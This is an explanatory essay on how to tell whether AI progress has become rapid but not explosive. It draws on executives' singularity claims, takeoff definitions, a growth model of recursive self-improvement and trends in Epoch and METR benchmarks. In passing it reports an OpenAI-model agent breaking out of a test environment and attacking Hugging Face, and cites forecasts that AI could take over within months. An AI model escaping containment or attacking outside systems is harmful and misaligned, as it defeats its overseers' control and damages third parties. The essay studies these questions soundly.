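# How to tell whether AI-driven change has become rapid but not explosive

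## What "rapid but not explosive" could mean

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, or in which its effects on the world speed up sharply. Writers have argued for some twenty years about how long a takeoff would last and whether anyone outside the leading project would have time to react. The related word "singularity" is older. The writer Vernor Vinge used it in 1993 for the point at which minds greater than human ones drive progress and build their own successors ever faster. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* made the word popular.

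For most of that time both words referred to the future. Since 2025 the heads of leading AI companies have used them in the present tense, sometimes adding that the change is gradual. Such change might be rapid but not explosive, meaning that capability or output grows much faster than before, but at a rate that then holds steady. In an explosion, growth feeds back on itself, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The two can look alike for a while, and few people making public claims have specified which they mean.

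### What company heads have claimed

The best-known statement came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He reported that scientists were already describing themselves as two or three times more productive than before AI, that researchers were using AI tools to build better AI, and that the money AI earned was paying for more infrastructure to run it. He called this use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems, which then do more of that work. Altman qualified the comparison by adding that this was not the same as a system updating its own code with complete autonomy. In its headline, IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* had him claiming that AI was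 already rewriting its own code, although the article quotes his denial further down.

Altman used "gentle" mostly to describe how the change would feel. He expected people to get used to each new wonder and living through the change to be "impressive but manageable". He was less consistent about the shape of the curve, and his essay can be read as describing either a steady trend or an explosion. He called the curve exponential and "one smooth curve", and a true exponential grows by the same percentage every year, which would mean that an existing trend is simply continuing. But he also expected the rate of technological progress to keep accelerating, and he imagined researchers doing a decade's work in a year, or in a month.

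Similar statements followed in 2026. In May Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, ended a Google product event by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026) reports his explanation that the word means "the era that we're in". It is hard to see what could refute him on that definition. He made a more definite claim in a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported in June. He said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

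"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on a podcast in July, days after an agent running on OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also covers a similar post by Elon Musk and the doubts of Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who wanted to see AI set its own goals and sustain itself before he would use the word. Other journalists interpreted the interview in nearly opposite ways. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) took Altman to mean that AI can now improve itself, while a Chinese summary, *奥尔特曼最新访谈* (茄子, 2026), has him describing an exponential that continues with no single tipping point. A month later he sounded almost like a sceptic, saying on another podcast that the economy has enormous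 inertia and that everyone, himself included, had been too ambitious about timing (Bai, 2026, *Altman ammette*). The two remarks are compatible if the first was about the technology and the second about customers' habits.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he also held that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry, though not yet in fully autonomous form. Anthropic's earlier *When AI builds itself* defined the term more strictly, as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and the company concluded, "We are not there yet". The two statements do not conflict, because Amodei was describing a matter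 of degree and his company a threshold.

In October his co-founder Jack Clark told economists, bankers and policymakers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here". In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) used "singularity" to mean AI drastically speeding up science and technology as a whole. As part of his case, he reported that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years.

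All these men have companies to finance, and Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft prospectus for a share offering. But Amodei was asking for a slowdown, which is not how executives usually promote a company to investors.

### Older meanings of slow and fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by how long it takes to go from a machine of about human level to one far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. According to the research group AI Impacts' summary of his book *Superintelligence*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The length mattered to him because institutions can respond to a change that takes decades but can do very little about one that is over within days.

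Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was more concerned with where the takeoff would happen. In the scenario he called "foom", or hard takeoff, a single AI improves itself until the rest of the world can't control it. "Soft takeoff" could then cover any other scenario. Current usage keeps the self-improvement but is looser about whether it happens in a single system. For example, the introduction to Ramez Naam's *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) uses "fast takeoff" and "FOOM" to mean capabilities shooting up as AI gets better at improving itself.

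The economist Robin Hanson objected that no one project would get so far ahead of the others. He expected machine intelligence to move the whole economy to a higher growth rate, as farming and industry had done. People called his view "slow takeoff", even though he thought the economy might then double in months.

In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined slow takeoff in a way that economists could test. The economy would double over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. He expected this to happen because he thought weaker AI systems would already have transformed the world by the time very powerful ones arrived. AI Impacts records a fuller wording, in which the four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling, and an eight-year doubling likewise comes before a two-year one.

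Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, since 2^(1/4) is about 1.19. An eight-year doubling takes about 9% a year, a two-year doubling 41%, and a one-year doubling 100%. World output now grows at roughly 3% a year and so doubles about every 23 years. "Slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense therefore means that for four years the entire world economy grows about six times as fast as it does now, which would be obvious even to non-specialists.

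Two invented histories show how the test sorts cases. Suppose world growth runs at 10%, 20%, 25%, 30%, 60% and 100% in six successive years. Output more than doubles over the first four years, two years before it doubles in one, so this is a slow takeoff. Now suppose growth runs at 3%, 3%, 3%, 10%, 20% and 100%. The four years before the final doubling add only 40%, so Christiano would call this fast. Both histories take six years and end at the same growth rate, but they differ in how much of the economy has changed before the last year. World output can be a late signal, however. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on an AI discussion forum, points out that AI may advance steadily within a small part of the economy and hardly move the total until near the end.

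The LessWrong post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that listeners take "slow" to mean a longer wait, when the people using it mean a rise without a sudden break. Such a rise could well finish at an earlier date, because people apply AI to AI development early and each gain helps with the next. In a sudden takeoff, nobody seriously does this until near the end. The post proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, with "soft" and "hard" as an acceptable second choice, and raises the concern that policymakers new to the subject would hear "slow" and relax.

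Several people who replied also objected to "smooth". One noted that a smooth takeoff can still be very short, if the same methods that produce the first transformative systems also produce superhuman ones within a year. Another recalled Christiano's version as the Industrial Revolution at a hundred times the speed, which would fit about 150 years of change into a year and a half. A third thought the gentler words would suggest that ordinary people could keep up, even though the change might look abrupt to them. The person with probably the most useful reply rejected all the pairs of terms, because "slow" means more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. They suggested that speakers name a starting point and an end point, then give a number for the time between them.

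Christiano's own recent forecasts make the complaint look reasonable. He now sits on OpenAI's board, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him, speaking for himself, on a "reasonable chance" of a catastrophe within six months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. His definition of "slow" never implied that there would be plenty of time.

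### Which quantity, and compared with what

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation non-profit METR, takes the classic definition of takeoff speed to be the time from AGI to superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) considers both endpoints too hard to pin down and proposes a measure based on progress in the physical world instead. Cotra asks how many years of progress, at the average pace of the last twenty years or so, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI did all their intellectual work. An answer of one means that the pace hasn't changed, and ten means a decade of progress every year. Cotra suspects that many people who expect AGI soon but are not especially worried assume that the physical world will take a long time to follow.

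Her yardstick has a stated quantity and baseline, while most of the public claims have neither. Altman's claim was about the technology in July and the economy in August. Clark compares Anthropic's code output with that of its first four years, Amodei compares the industry's progress with its pace before the summer of 2026, and Hassabis uses the Industrial Revolution as his comparison. The claims also lack a duration. In September, Amodei described a change he dated to roughly that summer, but a few fast months may be a burst rather than a new rate. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates claims about AI's direction from claims about speed and scale, so a person can agree that AI will automate much of AI research without accepting that this will happen within a few years.

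People mix up two quantities in particular, uplift and speed-up of progress. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a worker or team on their own tasks. Speed-up of progress is the present rate of capability gain divided by an earlier rate. One paragraph of Altman's essay has an example of each. Scientists who are two or three times more productive have an uplift of two or three, while doing a decade's research in a year would be a tenfold speed-up.

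Uplift can be far larger than the speed-up it produces. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, four of them spent writing code and six waiting for experiments to run on scarce chips. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 6.4 weeks, and the team finishes projects only about 1.6 times as fast. Even that gain may not reach the final product. Clark observes that research productivity has been falling for half a century in most countries while the number of researchers grew, and where ideas keep getting harder to find, some of the extra output only keeps progress from slowing. The speed-up can also be larger than the uplift, since a company that doubles its supply of chips may improve its models faster with no uplift at all.

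Clark puts the increase in code at Anthropic at almost tenfold, but this is a loose measure of uplift, because ten times the code need not be worth ten times as much. According to Mother Jones, METR sent four researchers to the company for 11 weeks, and they concluded in November that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, judged by scores on well-specified tests. Treating the tenfold figure as a speed-up would overstate METR's estimate by a factor of about five.

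### Three hypotheses

Once the quantity and baseline are fixed, there are three possibilities to test: the old trend continues, the rate rises to a higher level and stays there, or feedback keeps raising the rate.

A savings account shows the difference. If an account holding $1,000 keeps paying the 3% a year it always has, the old trend continues and the money doubles about every 23 years. The interest still grows in dollars, from $30 in the first year to $60 a year once the balance reaches $2,000. In that sense, people can truthfully call a trend "accelerating" even when its growth rate hasn't changed. If the bank raises the rate to 12% and leaves it there, the money doubles about every six years, which is rapid but not explosive. In the feedback case, the bank doubles the rate every time the balance doubles, so the account pays 3%, then 6%, 12% and 24%.

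| Years for the balance to grow from | Old trend: 3% throughout | Step up: 12% throughout | Feedback: rate doubles with the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $2,000 | 23.4 | 6.1 | 23.4 |
| $2,000 to $4,000 | 23.4 | 6.1 | 11.9 |
| $4,000 to $8,000 | 23.4 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| $8,000 to $16,000 | 23.4 | 6.1 | 3.2 |

A saver who checks the interest rate once and finds 12% knows that the old trend is over, but needs more readings to tell whether the rate will stay at 12% or keep rising to 24%. METR's rough factor of two is also a single reading. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, but someone else could accept the same factor of two and expect it to stay at two.

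Progress on test scores can be tracked by timing equal gains, since doubling isn't a useful measure for them. A score that rises ten points every year is improving at a steady rate, but if the first ten points take twelve months, the next ten take nine and the ten after that take six, the rate is rising.

A rising rate alone would not establish its cause. The bank might be raising its rates to match a competitor, regardless of the balance in the account. For AI, the obvious alternative explanation is spending. A company that buys more chips every year can make faster progress for as long as the money lasts, even if its models contribute nothing to the research. Evidence for the feedback hypothesis therefore has to show that better AI caused the acceleration and that the effect is strong enough to sustain itself, since a weak feedback loop can raise the rate of progress for a time and then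 fade.

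## What growth theory says separates fast growth from an explosion

A feedback loop can fade because research gets harder as a field advances. Better AI adds to the effort that goes into AI research, but each improvement also takes more effort than the last. Economists weigh these two effects with a standard model, which Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe innovation in general. Others have since applied it to AI.

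### The growth law

Let S stand for software efficiency, which doubles when researchers find a way to reach the same capability with half the computing. Let E stand for research effort, which for now just means the number of researchers. The law is:

growth rate of S = c × E^λ × S^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling S halves the percentage growth the same team achieves. The constant c sets the overall pace.

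While people do the research, S can grow at a steady rate only if E keeps growing. The gain from extra researchers has to cancel the loss from harder problems, so λ times the growth rate of E must equal β times the growth rate of S. S therefore grows λ/β times as fast as E. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times S doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

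Now suppose AI does all the research. When S doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so E doubles as well. Putting a multiple of S in place of E gives:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

If r is below 1, λ is smaller than β and the growth rate falls as S rises, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential, at a constant rate. If r is above 1, each gain adds more research effort than the harder problems use up, so the growth rate rises with S and there is an explosion.

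The constant does not affect which of these happens. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a similar model, in which higher baseline productivity speeds up research without making the feedback self-amplifying. Feedback can also become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. If organisations share their improvements, the whole field can be self-amplifying even when no single laboratory is, so a study of one company could miss it.

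### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes 12 months. If r is 1.3, the growth rate is proportional to S^0.3. Each doubling of S then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or about 1.23, so the next doubling takes about 0.81 times as long. Successive doublings take 12, 9.7, 7.9 and 6.4 months. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.23 times as long as the last, so the doublings take 12, 14.8, 18.2 and 22.4 months.

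| Months since the start | S if r = 0.7 | S if r = 1 | S if r = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.44 | 1.41 | 1.39 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 24 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| 36 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 15.8 |
| 48 | 8.9 | 16 | 103 |
| 60 | 13 | 32 | 11,000 |

During the first year, the explosive curve is slightly behind. After two years, S has grown by an average factor of 2.2 a year in the explosive case and 1.9 in the fizzling one. Nobody can measure software efficiency accurately enough to tell these rates apart. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists recent estimates from a threefold to a tenfold improvement a year, depending partly on which stages of development researchers count. A year or two of data therefore isn't enough to tell whether r is above or below 1, and curves fitted to benchmark scores have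 the same problem.

The real curves might separate sooner than the table shows. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) starts from a doubling time of 4.5 months. At that speed, the curves would reach the values in the 24-month row after nine months.

With r at 1.3, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to only 64 months. S would be infinite at that point, which is physically impossible. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth can reach such a point only if the time per cycle of the feedback loop falls rapidly towards zero, but training a leading model can currently take three months or more. Ord also describes growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, which would still count as an explosion.

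Growth can still be very rapid without an explosion when r is below 1, because the switch from human researchers to AI could raise research effort in one jump. If r is 0.7 and effort rises tenfold overnight, progress becomes about five times as fast (10^0.7), and the next doubling takes 2.4 months instead of 12. The pace then slows with every doubling, but it takes about three and a half years to fall back to one doubling a year. By then S has grown more than 200-fold, compared with about elevenfold at the old rate.

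### Partial automation and scarce chips

AI does not yet do all the research, so doubling S does not double research effort, E. Whether the loop sustains itself then depends on r multiplied by the pass-through, which is the percentage by which E rises when S rises by 1%. Under full automation, the pass-through is assumed to be 1. If r is 1.3, a pass-through below about 0.77 brings the product below 1, and the loop cannot sustain itself.

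Work that AI can't do reduces the pass-through as everything else gets faster. In the ten-week project described earlier, even instant coding would leave six weeks of waiting for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues expect this sort of imbalance to cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost $50 million each, and AI can find savings in only one. Total cost may fall quickly for a while, but it can't go below $50 million, so overall efficiency can't do more than double. Someone measuring efficiency would see its growth accelerate and then stall.

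The dispute over compute is harder to resolve. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and adding researchers does not add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If researchers can substitute for chips, a larger team can make more progress with the same chips by choosing its experiments more carefully. If the two are complements, like drivers and taxis, the extra researchers soon have no chips to run experiments on.

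In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to determine which is true from changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, but their results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues explain that the limited data suggest software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and the largest runs in the same proportion. But researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to much larger ones, and they may get better at it, though nobody outside the companies knows how far such extrapolation can go. METR reportedly found no bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop further acceleration, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks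 from the public version.

Compute may also limit how much a new algorithm helps. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also give a good reason to think this pattern may not always hold. Companies have been looking for algorithms that work at large scale because they were scaling up, and with a fixed supply of chips they would have reason to look for different ones.

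Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that after 2028 the internet will probably not produce new data fast enough to sustain even today's pace. Models can instead practise on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, and this may also work for much of AI research. Biology depends more on slow, expensive physical experiments.

The law already includes the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as β, and it is easy to count it twice. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. Ideas can get steadily harder to find even when r is 1.9, provided that extra research effort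 more than makes up for it.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can only estimate r from the period when people did nearly all the work. They do this by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this method with evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science.

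Chan and colleagues take their estimates of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three subfields of AI research in 2025 and measured effort in each by the number of people publishing papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, all in the explosive range. But the 90% intervals are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fizzle. Counting authors is also a crude method, because the estimate of r will be wrong if people in a neighbouring field contributed ideas and that field grew at a different rate.

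Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ above 1 looks suspicious because bigger groups normally duplicate some of their work, yet a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Compute was growing rapidly over the same years, so some of the progress attributed to more researchers may have come from more chips. In that case, r would be lower with a fixed supply of chips. Other errors make estimates of r too low, since most leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training run.

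λ may be even lower for AI agents doing research. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam argues that running many agents in parallel solves problems faster but adds little ability to solve harder ones. METR found something similar when it set agents to speed up the training of a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found cheap improvements at first, but performance levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per run, while money spent on human researchers kept producing gains for longer. That was a single task, and newer agents may do better.

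### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated whether AI can already sustain its own acceleration without more staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks.

In past models, tripling training compute came with a gain of about seven ECI points, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency would do the same. Each additional point therefore takes about 15% more efficiency. They set r at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs both roughly tripled each year. At that value, a 15% gain in efficiency makes further research about 15% harder, so a model that is one point better must add at least 15% to total research effort to keep progress from slowing.

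The economists estimate that each extra point a model scores actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic staff have since reported a fourfold uplift. If uplift rose from one, meaning no gain, to four over those 16 points, it grew by about 9% per point. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they add that uplift overstates the gain in total research effort, because research needs compute as well as labour.

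Even so, the conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so a 9% return would exceed it. The 9% is also an average. If uplift had risen from two to four over just the last four points, the recent return would be about 17%. And the calculation leaves out revenue from better models, some of which pays for more chips.

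Cunningham and Whitfill, who helped write the paper, call its calibration "very loose" in a note that METR (2026) published, and they do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. A randomised trial inside a laboratory, comparing how much research teams complete with successive models, would do the most to change the answer. It would also help to know how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown since 2024. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months, so total research effort may now be growing faster than the economists assumed. If efficiency is not also growing faster, r is lower than they thought.

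Naam is more sceptical, writing that the loop would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away". His chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two, so the difference must come mainly from the model's inputs. A gap as large as Naam's appears if labour accounts for only a third of research effort, which is roughly the share of training costs that went on researchers' salaries in one estimate. A fourfold uplift then adds about 3% per point to total effort, about a fifth of what is needed to sustain the loop, and a twofold uplift adds about 1.4%, about a tenth of what is needed.

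That is a reasonable way to correct for compute, but it assumes that labour's share stays the same while AI changes how research works. Laboratory records of how spending divides between staff, experiments and AI agents would test that assumption, as would measuring how much more research a company gets done when it spends more on agents. A factor of five or ten is also a less safe margin than it sounds, because uplift may be growing faster than ECI scores. Naam says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may do the same.

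### After full automation

Chan and colleagues agree that the gains from automation have not yet reached the threshold, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The group of 22 includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They focus mostly on what happens once AI can do all the research, which they think could be within a few years. They use "explosion" to mean that years of progress take months or less.

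They expect a workforce of about 20 million researchers, though they allow for ten times fewer or ten times more. OpenAI's chips can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, tokens being the fragments of words that language models produce. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million. This assumes that AI as good as an expert would need no more computing power than today's models do.

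To estimate how fast the explosion would be, they put the average λ and β from Ho and Whitfill's work into the growth law. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

This result is very sensitive to r. If r were 1.1 instead of about 1.4, with β unchanged, a tenfold increase in pace would take about five years. If r were below 1, the loop alone would never produce a tenfold increase. The growth law depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio, so the same r can produce different speeds. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is still 1.4, but the tenfold increase takes about 31 months.

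The paper acknowledges another weak point, the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to S. The available estimates of r measure how much compute it takes to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses while working. Improvements in training might instead produce better researchers, and no one knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. If a brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre ones could, the feedback could be stronger than the calculation assumes.

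It would be most useful to measure r with compute held fixed, because the calculation describes that situation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly give some teams more researchers and others more compute, then compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the staff alone made little difference, most of the case for a software-driven explosion would disappear.

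## What benchmark trends show

People outside the laboratories cannot measure r directly, but they can check whether public models are making equal gains in less and less time. Two measures, the ECI and METR's time horizon, go back far enough for this.

### How the two measures work

Any single benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything on it. To combine many of them in the ECI, Epoch AI uses a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the AI models at the same time. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the researchers give a formula of this kind for a smaller index that covers only mathematics:

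probability of a correct answer = σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ (sigma) turns the result into a probability, which is 50% when ability equals difficulty.

Suppose a is 1, an easy question has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 4. A model with an ability of 2 gets the easy question right 88% of the time and the hard one 12% of the time. With an ability of 4, the figures are 98% and 50%, and with an ability of 6, they are nearly 100% and 88%. Both rises in ability are the same size, but the second adds less than two percentage points on the easy question, so someone who had only easy questions would think that progress had stalled.

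The ECI's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 by definition, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR hires skilled programmers to attempt most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from how long the task takes people. The curve uses the logarithm of that time, as Epoch AI explains in *METR Time Horizons*, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten to twenty. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter version.

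A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much sooner. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

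On both measures, a straight line means a steady rate, and an explosion would bend the line upwards. A model frontier that gains 14 ECI points every year follows a straight line, and so does a time horizon with a constant doubling time, because METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every four months grows eightfold.

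A more basic objection to reading anything into these shapes is that no scale of AI capability has equal units in the way that degrees Celsius do, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out. Nobody knows whether going from 140 to 145 on the ECI is as large an improvement as going from 155 to 160, so a line that is straight on one reasonable scale could be curved on another. A sudden change in slope is harder to attribute to the choice of scale, because stretching a scale smoothly would not put a kink in the line, and two differently built scales would be unlikely to have one at about the same time by chance.

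### Epoch's search for an acceleration

Epoch looked for such a change in April 2026 by fitting eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| Curve | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Stays the same |
| Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Jumps once, then stays the same |
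| Line with at most one bend | Changes at most once, at a date the data determine |
| Line with a logarithmic term | Keeps rising, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | Keeps rising, with the exponent setting how quickly |
| Exponential | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | Rises without limit as a fixed date approaches |

Reasoning models are models that work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024.

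A flexible curve can nearly always fit past data, so Epoch judged the curves by how well they predicted later scores. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on what came next, then added another data point and repeated. The main comparison used errors over the following six months. Epoch also prepared the data in four ways, partly so that more frequent model releases would not look like faster progress. Finally, it removed observations to see whether that changed which curve predicted best.

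Progress on three of the four measures had clearly sped up compared with a single straight-line trend from 2023. On those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast as other models. But several curves with a continually rising rate did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch could not settle on a precise growth rate.

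Progress on WeirdML had not sped up, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and Epoch suggests that companies had not focused their recent training on work under such constraints. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect. If Epoch's explanation about training is right, the acceleration is narrower than it appears from the ECI.

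The result is good evidence that progress moved to a faster rate, but much weaker evidence that the rate then stayed constant. Explosive growth can look like a straight line for a year or two, as in the growth model, and Epoch had only about a year and a half of data on reasoning models. A straight line and an explosive curve also have little time to diverge in a six-month forecast. The two-line fit had an advantage too, because Epoch chose where to divide the models after reasoning models were known to be a breakthrough.

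The speed-up came in late 2024, before studies had clearly found that AI made engineers more productive, which suggests that AI-driven research did not cause it. Epoch notes that within a few months, companies let models use more computing while answering, trained them to write out their reasoning, and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. If expanding reinforcement learning from a small base caused some of the speed-up, that part could fade once such training takes up a large share of a company's chips.

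### Has the rate kept rising?

In a newer analysis, with data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models had improved at a steady 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for earlier models. The underlying scores can be used to measure how long equal gains took.

| ECI level | First public model to reach it | Release date | Days since previous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | o1 | 17 December 2024 | – |
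| 145 | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 120 |
| 150 | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 113 |
| 155 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 133 |

If anything, the five-point steps have become slightly longer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points, which lets us compare this trend with the earlier growth model. In that model, a fully automated loop with r at 1.3 would make each step about a fifth shorter than the last. If the first step had still taken 120 days, public models would have reached 160 in early December 2025, four and a half months before they did, so their progress did not speed up as the model describes.

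A weaker loop is harder to rule out. If each step had been 5% shorter than the last, models would have reached 160 about seven weeks early. At the current rate, scores rise by less than two points in that time. The 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from 159 to 165, so a two-point difference could easily be measurement error.

If Epoch's trend continues, a model that sets a new record on 1 January 2027 should score about 170, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. A score well above 176 would be evidence that the rate had risen again. No model set a new record between Claude Fable 5 in June and the end of Epoch's data in September, but a company can cause such a gap by delaying a release. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about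 a sixth faster than Epoch's rate, and the two versions may not be directly comparable.

The time horizon's growth rate depends on the starting date used. In January, METR (2026) published new estimates after expanding its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The ranges in brackets are confidence intervals, which METR did not give for every period.

| Period | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks |
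|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down each column, as it would with either an explosion or a single increase in the growth rate. Each later starting date leaves out more of the slow early years, so the average doubling time falls even if the growth rate rose only once.

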